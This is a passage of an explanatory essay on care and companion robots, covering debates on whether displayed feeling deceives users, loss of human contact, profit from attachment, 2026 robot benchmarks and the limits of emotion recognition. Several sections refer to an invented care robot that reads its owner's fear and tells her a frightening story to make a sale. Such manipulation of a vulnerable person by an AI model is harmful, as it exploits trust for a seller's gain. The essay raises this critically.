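Other results are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone. The 30 with an AI care robot improved on loneliness, isolation and depression compared with the 30 without one. The review also describes a study of another robot, Hyodol, in which some groups of users became slightly less lonely, but the change was not statistically significant. None of the robots in the pooled studies could lift a person out of bed, so the evidence supports robot companionship better than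 it supports the full projected machine.

### Whether displayed feeling deceives people

In the 1980s Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck imagined a "geriatric robot" that would bathe and feed old people and, best of all, listen to their stories again and again. *Robots Like Me* quotes their description, which ends "And it means it." Critics object that a robot can't be sincere, however well it listens.

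Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, calls what chatbots offer "pretend empathy" because their responses come from the internet and not from lived experience (Harvard Gazette, *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends*, 2023). In *Artificial Intimacy*, Cooperman (2026) quotes her view that a program deceives whenever it says "I". Turkle's larger fear, described on her website, is that people will lower their idea of care to what machines can supply.

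Sharkey and Sharkey argue that deception doesn't require intent. Birds avoid the edible viceroy butterfly because it looks like the monarch, although the viceroy doesn't intend to deceive them. Some people with dementia come to believe that an ordinary toy doll is a real baby, and will give up their bed for it. By the same reasoning, a woman who believes that her robot loves her is deceived, even if its manufacturer never meant to fool anyone. Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its effects, so they can accept a robotic seal that comforts a distressed patient.

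Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* separates three cases that this argument treats as one. A robot can mislead someone about the outside world, display a feeling it doesn't have, or hide something about itself, such as a camera that keeps recording when the robot's head is turned away. Danaher argues that the second case is not best thought of as deception and that the third is closer to betrayal. On this view, the care robot's sympathetic voice matters less than the hidden sales target it serves. That seems right for an owner who knows what a robot is, but less so for one with dementia.

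Kate Devlin, professor of AI and society at King's College London, doubts that most users are deceived. In Byline Times' *There's a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel* (2026), she says that many know the AI isn't real and are happy to live with it as if it were. She compares this to loving a character in a novel. But she has also begun to hear users say, "I know it's not real, but my one is real." They may be playing along knowingly, or they may be starting to believe it. Devlin acknowledges that companies keep their data from researchers, who have to rely on discussion forums and users' self-reports.

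People may stay just as attached to a robot when they know it is a machine. *Granny and the robots* cites a study in which researchers showed children how two MIT robots worked, and the children still thought of the robots as possible friends. Some older people may worry that their robot will forget them while they are away from home, according to *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* (2024). Having a robot regularly remind its owner that it is a machine would be more honest, but the owner might miss it just as much.

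### Losing touch with other people

An owner might come to prefer the robot to people because it is easier company, never needing help or repeating the same stories. Turkle worries most about children, and in an essay for The New York Times she warned that emotional ties to such machines lead to an "empathic dead end". Sharkey and Sharkey likewise fear that a child with a robot that always agrees would miss out on the give and take of friendship. They admit that this is speculative, since testing it would be unethical. For babies, they point to children in Romanian orphanages and to infant monkeys raised with artificial mothers, but both groups were deprived of nearly all normal care, unlike a child who has parents and school friends as well as a robot.

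The owner could also end up more alone without changing her own behaviour. *Granny and the robots* imagines a family telling one another, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to". *In the Hands of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that even if robots could do some of the work in care homes, economic pressure would reduce residents' human contact. Someone who comes to clean the floor may also be the only person a resident talks to that day. Better engineering wouldn't solve this problem and might make it worse, because a more capable robot gives relatives and managers a better excuse to stay away.

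People in the Tokyo trial's robot group had 36.6 contacts a month with friends and relatives before the trial and 36.8 after it, and the control group also hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring, but the confidence interval runs from about eight fewer contacts a month to eight more, so the result doesn't rule out a loss of a fifth. The trial also lasted only four weeks, which is a short time for a family to change its habits.

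Robots can bring people together too. When researchers filmed care home residents with Paro, the residents talked to one another more and made fewer snide remarks. An 84-year-old man talked much more to his children after he got AIBO, Sony's robotic dog, because it gave them something to talk about. *Granny and the robots* reports both cases and points out that such benefits don't depend on deceiving anyone.

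### Who profits from attachment

An owner's fondness for her robot is valuable to a company that charges her for it every month. net.wars' *Intimacy capitalism* (2026) takes its title from Sue-Anne Teo's term for the combination of human-like design, data collection and profit. One worry it describes is that a subscription service would end the relationship when the customer stopped paying. Its author, Wendy Grossman, compared such companies to a spirit medium whose client believes the medium is her only link to someone who has died. Teo replied that mediums, unlike these companies, can't operate on a large scale.

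A human-looking robot could make people even easier to exploit. People judge one another quickly and mostly unconsciously, and they lower their guard with someone who seems trustworthy. This usually works because the other person has similar instincts and tends to reciprocate. A robot with a human face and voice could trigger the same trust without having any of those instincts, much as a charming psychopath does. A company that earns money from its users' attention would have a reason to build such a robot. Someone could also exploit existing trust by replacing a familiar robot with an identical one, or by building one that looked like a relative. One argument is that, since looking human brings few benefits, robots that people can't immediately tell from humans should be banned.

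The evidence on loneliness somewhat supports this argument. If a robotic seal helps about as much as a humanoid, people would lose little if care robots looked like machines. But people also get attached to vacuum cleaners, so a ban on humanlike robots would do more to prevent impersonation than dependence.

People seem more troubled when a robot imitates a particular person. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (2025), professional carers called it fake and deceptive to give Pepper the voice of someone the user loves. *Granny and the robots* describes a smart home that used a real recording instead of an imitation. When a man with dementia went near the front door at night, it played his daughter's voice encouraging him to go back to bed. The system as a whole improved his sleep.

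### The alternative to a robot

Someone who speaks to nobody from Monday to Friday has much less to lose from living with a robot than a widow whose daughter visits every day. Murayama and Takase (2026), in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, found tentative support for this in a further analysis of the Tokyo trial. Among 67 participants, loneliness fell by about two points more for each step down a three-step scale of social contact. They present this as a hypothesis for future trials because the analysis didn't compare the same people with and without the robot.

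Grossman reports Devlin's view that people in relationships with AI are often not isolated, and that some tell her they are happily married. This undermines the stereotype of the lonely victim, but it also makes loneliness a less relevant justification for the machines among those users, since a happily married person has a relationship that the machine could displace.

*Granny and the robots* points out that a prisoner in solitary confinement might benefit from a robot but would benefit far more from friendly company. Trials that compare a robot with nothing, as the Tokyo trial did, can't show whether a visitor who held the person's hand and chatted would help more.

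Turkle rejects the choice between a machine and loneliness, according to *Relational artifacts*, a note on a seminar she gave in 2005. This makes sense as a political position, because a society that accepts robots as company may find it easier to stop paying for visitors. It is less helpful in individual cases. In the London Review of Books (2006), Turkle described a woman in a nursing home near Boston who sat with Paro, sad because her son had broken off contact with her, and nobody could order him to come back.

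### What would change people's minds

A fairer trial would give one group a robot, spend the same amount on human visits for a second group and offer a third group nothing. It would last at least a year and measure both loneliness and how often family visited. The case for companion robots would be much weaker if they did no better than the human visits, if relatives came less often, or if the benefits wore off with the novelty. The novelty did wear off at one Japanese care home, where the director said that stuffed animals were more popular than a talking robot called ifbot. Residents enjoyed the robot for about a month, and then it sat in a corner for most of two years.

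Sharkey and Sharkey want manufacturers to produce convincing evidence of benefit before selling robots to care for vulnerable people, as drug companies must, so a good result in such a trial should matter to them. If family contact also did not decline over the year, the displacement argument would be much weaker. The worry about profit would be weaker if owners could cancel without distress and did so when the robot stopped being useful. Devlin would have reason to reconsider if company records showed that many contented users were gradually withdrawing from other people.

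No trial could settle every objection to such robots. The philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that people have a duty to see the world accurately, and that enjoying a robotic pet as if it were a real animal violates that duty. He could accept that a robot had made an old woman happier and still think its makers had wronged her.

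## How soon could robots move well enough to live among people?

The robot that helped the stroke patient down the corridor had to walk at his pace, keep a hand under his elbow and stop when he did. In late 2026 robots could walk across a room and do one rehearsed factory job correctly more than nine times in ten. They still failed at much ordinary housework, and nursing a frail person is harder. Much simpler movements might help a robot influence someone, such as looking at the person, nodding at the right moment and perhaps holding out a hand. Companies already make robots that do some of this.

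### From a spoken request to a movement

Suppose someone asks a humanoid robot to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 did this with a set of models that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes how two of the models divide the work, which goes roughly like this:

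1. A planning model takes the request and the camera images, finds the can, the bin and the shelf, and breaks the job into steps, such as walking to the table and picking up the can.
2. A second model, which engineers call a vision-language-action model, takes the current step in words along with the latest images and turns them into commands for the motors, from the feet to the fingertips.
3. The robot moves a little, the cameras capture the result, and the second model issues new commands.
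4. The planning model tracks progress. If the can has slipped, it has the robot try again, and if the can is in the hand, it starts the next step.

The fourth step is harder than it sounds, because the robot has to notice when something is finished. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's planning model identifies such moments with 91.3% accuracy and is off by 0.96 seconds on average. Google gives the example of knowing when to stop pouring coffee, where a one-second delay can make the cup overflow.

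The second model can be written as a function:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, q_t, \ell)$$

Here $o_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $q_t$ for the current positions of the robot's joints, $\ell$ for the instruction, $a_t$ for the next motor command, and $\theta$ for the millions or billions of numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A roboticist explains the usual training method in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A person remotely guides the robot through the same task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings to issue the commands the person would have issued.

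The weakness of this method is that people who do a task well rarely show how to recover from a mistake. If the robot's hand ends up two centimetres from anywhere the operator's hand went, the model has no example to follow, and a wrong movement takes the hand even further from the recorded positions. Google DeepMind tries to cover more situations with simulation. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), its Gemini 4 Argon model generates thousands of simulated rehearsals from one filmed scene, and the company also trains on 5,000 hours of touch data that several kinds of robot can share.

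General-purpose language models offer another route, because they can write code that moves a robot without any special training in movement. In July 2026 Anthropic found that such models mostly failed when they drove the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller engineers had already trained. Two months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could specify the exact positions a gripper should move to, as Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes. But it had to stop for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. Those pauses do no harm when a robot is stacking blocks, but they would be too long if it had to steady someone who was losing their balance.

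### Hands, people and other people's homes

Google DeepMind's July results show how uneven robot hands still are. With five-fingered hands, Apollo 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and used a dustpan successfully in 32%. Simple two-fingered grippers succeeded in 74% of general pick-and-place attempts, but those tasks were easier. Screwing a bulb in is probably harder than unscrewing it because of the first half-turn, when the robot has to line up a thread it can't see, with its own fingers in the way. A bulb that is already in its socket is already lined up.

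A sense of touch should help with this, but it may matter less than engineers assumed. The roboticist in Scientific American had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, then learned that the company Physical Intelligence had done both using only cameras and more demonstrations. Touch sensing also isn't enough by itself. The company 1X gave its home robot, NEO, hands with touch sensing and force control, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) points out that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

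People pose a different difficulty because they move. When a person comes too close, Google DeepMind's planning model can bring the robot to a safe stop. That is sensible in a factory, but a care robot that stops whenever someone comes close can't help anyone out of a bath. It would have to tell whether a hand is reaching for support or pushing it away, and then push back with the right force. The robot might also fail to stop. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes earlier models, warned that the feature was not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

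Unfamiliar homes add problems that nobody thought to test for. In Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, an engineer from Fauna Robotics recalls that the company's robot walked well on almost every surface until it tripped on a high-friction, textured carpet. The company responded by buying a lot of carpets. Fetch Robotics tested its warehouse picking robot in a simulation that assumed people would always go to the nearest robot. Real people didn't always do so, and this slight mismatch made a huge difference to its algorithms' performance.

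The most encouraging result on homes comes from the Californian company Figure, whose humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed, and a trial counted as complete only if the robot finished the whole job. Robots trained the same way but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. These are the company's own figures, and it had trained the robots on those three chores elsewhere. Still, a sixfold improvement from one change in the data suggests that engineers can improve robots' performance in unfamiliar homes fairly quickly.

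### A factory line and a simulated kitchen

Google DeepMind announced an improved model in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable model of this kind. The company tried it on Apollo 2 robots at working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and laid them in trays in the order each car needed. By the company's own figures, they succeeded 96% of the time in what Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) calls a pilot test.

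Unlike most robot demonstrations, this was real factory work. But it was only one job, and Apptronik's chief executive said the models had improved a great deal over a few weeks of extra training before they moved to the factory. The 96% success rate also doesn't show how fast the robots worked. The remaining 4% would matter more at home, where a dropped pan of hot soup could put the robot's owner in hospital, than in a factory, where a dropped bracket would do almost no harm. With the same reliability, a robot that handled 50 objects a day would get about two of them wrong. It would complete a chore of 20 such steps without a mistake only 44% of the time ($0.96^{20} \approx 0.44$), although it could still finish more often if it noticed its mistakes and fixed them.

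Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said that closing this last gap would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, added that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular jobs and the ability to do many different ones. A factory can choose accuracy. It can also change the robot's surroundings, as BMW did when it added safety barriers and partitions for a ten-month pilot of Figure's robots in South Carolina. A home robot needs both accuracy and versatility, and few people would want barriers and partitions in their homes.

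The second test covers more tasks but involves no physical robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave nine language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

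Four tasks accounted for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in every attempt at walking to a goal, playing a toy piano, working an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. Across all nine models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Grasping seems to be the main problem. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, notes that every model that got a box onto a shelf pressed it between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate experiment, the firm told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. The test also left out some of the hardest parts of living with people. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, and none of the ten tasks included a person.

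Results were worse on longer jobs. In *Robots' Last Exam*, a test released on 28 November 2026, nine models attempted 16 complete workflows, such as preparing a drink in a café. None finished any of them when controlling a realistic simulated robot body, according to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five when it controlled free-floating grippers instead of a body. It also completed 46 of 80 short tasks that the testers had set up for it in advance, so much of the difficulty is in completing a long series of steps without an error that spoils the rest.

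These robots are also slow, though some of that is easy to fix. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by a group called Robocurve in which GPT-6.2 Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. When Robocurve let the same model adjust its speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten attempts and took a median of four minutes, which is still a long time for this task.

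### Robots that help and robots that emote

Home robots that companies have announced or put on sale tend to move either usefully or expressively. UBTech's U1 companion robot talks and moves expressively, but it does no housework and runs for about four hours on a charge. The Yansyn-X2 can shed tears but can't walk.

NEO, a household robot made by 1X, is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body to make contact with people safer. 1X charges $20,000 for early access, or $499 a month. In one early press test, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. A person in a virtual reality headset was controlling every movement, according to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on the robot. The test therefore didn't measure NEO's intelligence,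 but it did show that the robot's body was slow even under human control.

By default, NEO is supposed to work by itself, starting with basic chores and doing more over time. When it doesn't know how to do something, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee who steers it remotely, and the recordings help train the robot. The lights around its ears change colour while someone is connected. For some tasks, at least until the software improves, this means letting a stranger see inside the owner's home. 1X is more open about remote control than Tesla was in 2024, when Elon Musk didn't mention on stage that people were remotely controlling part of what the company's Optimus robots did at a public event.

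### Why the social movements may arrive first

A robot needs different movements to do chores than to hold someone's attention. To load a dishwasher, it has to balance, reach, grip a wet plate with the right force, and release it within a centimetre or so of the right place so that it doesn't fall. A robot bolted to a table can seem attentive by using a couple of motors to turn its head towards whoever is speaking and a few more to raise its eyebrows. These gestures also need less precision, since a nod that stops two centimetres too low still looks like a nod.

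Parts for social movement are also cheaper than the best robot hands. Sharpa, whose hands Google DeepMind used on Apollo 2, charges $50,000 for each of its best hands, according to ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026. A pair would cost five times as much as a whole NEO. A face doesn't need parts this expensive. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, describes a NEO head without a body that could sit on a mantelpiece and control household devices.

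Timing is the hardest part of this. People usually answer each other within a fraction of a second, but the Pepper robot in the study by Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues paused for about three seconds before every reply. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which also adds a delay. But a small program on the robot itself could keep the robot's eyes on the speaker and make it nod during pauses while the larger model generates a reply.

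Touch is an exception, because putting a hand on someone's shoulder requires much of the same control as handling a wet plate, and the touch can startle or hurt the person. A robot can avoid most of the difficulty by letting the person touch it instead. Paro, a robotic seal, does this by sitting in people's laps.

The care robot in the invented example could therefore tell its frightening story about a fall, with a worried face and a well-timed pause, years before any robot could pick its owner up off the floor. Better engineering alone won't settle whether the face would make the story more convincing. But clumsy hands may limit an expressive robot's influence by limiting how long it keeps anyone's attention. The residents who lost interest in the talking robot ifbot after a month had no practical reason to keep using it. A robot that did the laundry every day would give its owner a reason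 to keep it switched on.

### Forecasts, and who is making them

Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, gave one of the few forecasts precise enough to check. In August 2026 he said that robots would reach their "ChatGPT moment" in two to three years at best (2028 or 2029) and five to ten at worst (2031 to 2036). He defined the moment as when robots can complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings after a spoken or written instruction. Wang sells humanoids, and his company's investors could gain or lose a lot of money depending on whether he is right. Huxiu's *具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"再引争议* (2026) reports that Unitree's share price had nearly halved from its peak after one of its robots came last in its heat of a 100-metre race. The race is weak evidence against Wang's forecast, because sprinting is a poor test of whether a robot can do housework.

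Better evidence against his early date is that scores fall when the setting changes. Leading robot models succeed more than 97% of the time on a standard benchmark with fixed scenes, Huxiu notes, but one of them succeeded only 54% of the time on another benchmark with more varied kitchens and chores. Figure's 56% in real homes is similar, but it covers three chores, whereas Wang's definition includes most of what an owner might ask.

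Playground, a company that ranks robot models, gives a faster forecast in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). It reports that in November the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark with real robots, taking about 30 minutes and $115 in computing for each success. If progress continues at the pace since September, Playground expects models to complete nine in ten of these tasks within a year, at about 3 minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it expects them to complete about a quarter. Playground sells no robots, but it offers to evaluate companies' models, so it benefits from interest in the field.

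The gap between nine in ten and a quarter comes from three months of data. Roughly three-quarters of the recent gain on Playground's index came from two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, within eight days. Playground suspects that their developers have begun to train them specifically for robots. If so, the jump could be a one-time gain from attention to a neglected skill, or the start of sustained work on it by the largest AI companies. The second seems at least as likely, since the same companies have improved quickly at most things they have trained for.

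Roboticists disagree about this too. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model could plausibly do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton replied that Astra is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot. ChinaTalk's reporters left the November conference convinced that general-purpose robots are still a long way off. A year earlier, one roboticist had told them that even a perfect robot brain would be only about 20% of the way to making a real difference, because so much else has to work.

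For tidying, folding and fetching, Wang's faster dates look possible if even part of the recent acceleration lasts. Lifting and bathing people is harder to forecast because none of the task scores above measured how safely a robot touches a person, so there is no trend to extend. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time would be useful for cleaning, but that rate would be unacceptable for lifting someone out of bed.

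| What to watch | Late 2026 | What would show that home robots are on track |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar homes | Figure's robots finish 56% of trials on three chores they had trained for | More than 80%, on chores the owner chooses |
| Whole jobs | No model finishes any of 16 workflows in a simulated body | Most workflows finished, on physical robots |
| Speed | About 30 minutes for each hard task completed | Close to the time a person takes |
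| Human operators | NEO's owners book an employee for unfamiliar tasks | Months of use with nobody connected |
| Contact with people | The robot stops when someone comes too close | Independent trials of lifting and steadying frail people |

Sales are a less reliable sign. Huxiu reports that shipments of humanoids nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but more than 60% went to research and education, and fewer than a fifth went into production work. Meeting NEO's delivery dates, 2026 in the United States and from 2027 elsewhere, would show that 1X can build robots, but not how much housework, such as laundry, they can do.

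## How well can machines read feelings and predict behaviour?

The care robot in the invented example was more likely to make a sale because it detected fear in its owner's voice and could predict what a frightened person would buy. Real systems have parts of both abilities. Language models answer written questions about emotions better than most people do, and one model predicts choices in psychology experiments better than the theories psychologists developed for them. But machines are much worse at recognising what the person in front of them feels, and predicting a person's behaviour accurately isn't enough to work out how to change it.

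### From a signal to a label

Emotion recognition software starts with a signal, such as video of a face or someone's voice, words, posture or pulse. It reduces the signal to *features*, measurements that might vary with emotion. For a face, these can be action units, a standard set of numbered muscle movements in which unit 1, for example, raises the inner eyebrows. For a pulse, they might be the heart rate and how much it varies. A model then turns the features into a label, such as "sad", or scores for how pleasant and how agitated the feeling is.

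Systems that use several signals can merge all the features at the start, make a separate prediction from each signal and combine the predictions at the end, or use a neural network to learn how much weight to give each signal.

The model learns to assign labels from examples that people have labelled. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual sources, including actors playing scenes in pairs, people reacting to scripted situations, podcasts and television dialogue. In most large collections, outside observers label each clip and nobody asks the speaker what she felt, so a model trained on these clips learns to predict how an observer would label her feelings.

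El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured how much difference this makes. They trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech, then tested them on 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. They scored the models with the concordance correlation coefficient:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

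Here $x$ stands for the model's ratings, $y$ for the ratings it is meant to match, $\mu$ for an average, $\sigma^2$ for a variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ for the covariance of the two sets of ratings. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 when the ratings are unrelated. It also falls if a model ranks the speakers correctly but rates them all as too cheerful.

A model that used the speakers' voices scored 0.48 against the observers' ratings of how agitated the speakers were, but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. Most of the models scored between 0.26 and 0.34 against the speakers' ratings of how pleasant their feelings were. Human observers did no better at matching the speakers' ratings, scoring about −0.04 for agitation and 0.30 for pleasantness. The models seem to have learned to judge feelings as the observers do, with the same limits.

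The results were much better when the subject mattered to the speaker. One language model scored 0.8 on pleasantness for the most personally significant monologues. The same model judged which monologues were significant, so it may have selected the ones it could read easily. The finding is still plausible, because people usually show their feelings more plainly when they talk about something important to them. The care robot's owner prefers not to talk about her nights, though her feelings might be easy to read if she did.

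The score may also depend on when people are asked about their feelings. In another collection, actors rated their own feelings after watching recordings of themselves, and their ratings agreed far better with observers' ratings, at 0.56 for agitation and 0.78 for pleasantness. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay is the likely reason. People who watch themselves on video are partly acting as observers, so a company could report higher accuracy just by asking them later.

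Even people's own labels for their feelings leave a lot out. In *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026), participants described their feelings with words such as "tired" or "hopeful", then wrote journal entries and talked to a chatbot. The labels often turned out to cover several feelings, such as loneliness, guilt and uncertainty. A robot that correctly labelled its owner "tired" might miss the feeling that mattered most.

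### What a face shows

The best-known objection to emotion recognition concerns faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for the common belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have their own facial expression. Software can infer fear from a face only if frightened people usually make the expected expression and people who aren't frightened rarely make it. Barrett and colleagues call the first requirement reliability and the second specificity.

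They found that the evidence for reliability was weak. In an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, the expected facial expression appeared in an average of 19% of emotional events, ranging from 15% to 25% for individual emotions. Most studies didn't report how often the expression appeared without the emotion, so specificity is largely unknown, but a study of smiles gives some reason to doubt that it is high. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight gave the kind of smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight did so while interacting with someone.

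The effect on the care robot can be worked out with Bayes' rule. Suppose people make the expected face in 19% of frightened moments and 6% of other moments. The 6% is invented, since the studies rarely give a figure. The robot starts with a 40% estimate that its owner is afraid. If it then sees the face, its estimate becomes

$$P(\text{fear} \mid \text{face}) = \frac{0.19 \times 0.4}{0.19 \times 0.4 + 0.06 \times 0.6} \approx 0.68$$

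This is about as high as the estimate that led the robot to tell its frightening story. But on these figures, the robot would see the face only about 11% of the time. Otherwise its estimate would slip from 40% to 36%, and it would learn almost nothing from the camera.

Cultural differences make it even harder to read emotions from faces. Americans associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret it as a threat. People also make the standard expressions much more consistently when asked to pose an emotion than when they feel it, so a system trained on posed photographs mainly learns the conventional poses. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a study in which even professional actors portrayed the same emotion with many different expressions and used similar expressions for different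 emotions.

Barrett and colleagues accept that faces carry some information about emotion. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, though the reviewers think a face's meaning depends heavily on context. They point out that in every test of this kind someone has to judge which emotion was present, so what researchers call accuracy is agreement between judgements. This weakens their own 19% figure a little. If a film clip meant to frighten people only amused some of them, researchers would count their smiles as failures to show fear.

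### Adding voice, words and surroundings

Defenders of emotion recognition can accept most of this and reply that nobody has to judge a face by itself. A person sees the face, hears the voice and knows what has just happened, and a machine could do the same. Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. The robot's 40% estimate amounts to odds of 2 to 3 that its owner is afraid. If a tight voice is three times as likely in a frightened person, and changing the subject is twice as likely, the odds become

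$$\frac{2}{3} \times 3 \times 2 = 4$$

or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance. The multiplication is valid only if the two signals are independent once the robot allows for whether she is afraid. A sore throat could both tighten her voice and make her reluctant to talk, and the robot would then count one cause twice.

Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Face Is Not All You Need*, tested how well seven AI models, mostly small and cheap ones, could recognise emotions when parts of a video were degraded or missing. They took 2,000 clips from social media and existing research collections, degraded the faces in some, and removed the sound or the picture from others. The models chose among seven emotions. The voice clearly helped when the face was hard to read. With facial details missing, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 49.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed emotions and false alarms,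 and 37.3 when the sound was missing too.

Overall, though, the best model chose the right emotion only 51% of the time when it had every signal, compared with about 14% for random guessing. No model recognised more than 22% of the clips that showed disgust. More signals didn't always help. GPT-5 mini was right 27% of the time with every signal and 50% of the time with only the sound. The clips seem to have differed between these conditions, which may explain some of the gap. But Jia and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to shift their attention to whichever signals are still informative.

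Other systems have scored higher. GPT-5.4 scored 70% at judging the emotions that people expressed in single videos from *E³mo-Bench* (2026). *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (2026) reports 78.9% on a different set of tests for a model trained specifically on emotions. The clips and labels differ too much to rank these results against each other, but the scores suggest that training on emotions and larger models would raise the 51% considerably.

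Conflicting signals are a harder problem. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) found that models judging the same utterances from the words, the sound or the picture disagreed systematically. Someone who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice may be lying, tired or fine. More sensors don't settle the question, but knowing how that person usually says it might.

A home robot would have that advantage. Much of Barrett and colleagues' objection is to rules that are supposed to work for everyone, whereas a robot that had lived with one woman for a year could learn that she hums when she is worried. But to learn this, it would need to know when she was worried, which she might not tell it.

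### Knowing the story and reading the room

AI systems get some of their highest scores on tests that don't require observing a person. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the model must choose whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions are about how to calm a crying colleague or cope with an ungrateful boss. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies of the tests. The researchers ran the tests in December 2024 and January 2025, so current models probably do at least as well.

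The right answers came from experts and from psychological theories about which situations produce which emotions. The models therefore agreed with psychologists more often than the human test-takers, many of whom were students. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data, since the full lists for several of the tests are online. But memorisation can't explain all the results, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests. These were about as difficult for 467 people as the originals, and most of the new situations didn't closely resemble any of the old ones.

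Schlegel and colleagues left out a part of one of their source tests that covers recognising emotions from nonverbal cues. This omission matters for a robot because the question about Alfonso includes the fact about his supervisor that explains his relief, while a robot that saw him smiling in a corridor would have to find that out.

Predicting how most people would react to something is a separate skill from recognising how one person has reacted. Suominen (2026), in *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, asked GPT-4 and 519 people to rate the feelings that emotional videos and images produced. A model that does this well might predict that a video of a spider will frighten most viewers. It would still be wrong about a viewer who keeps tarantulas and enjoys the video, unless it had information about her pets or detected her delight.

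Models also do well when people perform emotions for a test. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* reports that GPT-4o identified 86% of the expressions in a standard set of posed photographs, although the models it describes often mistook fear for surprise. Akben, Gude and Ajjan found that models did better on average than human participants at matching photographs of eyes to words for mental states. *When the body speaks and the tone echoes* reports that one of Google's Gemini models recognised basic emotions in voice recordings with near-human accuracy. The owner of a care robot may try to hide emotions that a performer in such a recording tries to make recognisable.

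Machines performed much worse in the test that came closest to the projected robot. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) had 20 people aged 22 to 90 each hold two conversations of about five minutes with a humanoid robot called Sanbot Elf. One program judged the participants' emotions from their faces, and a language model did so from what they said. Afterwards the participants reported what they had felt.

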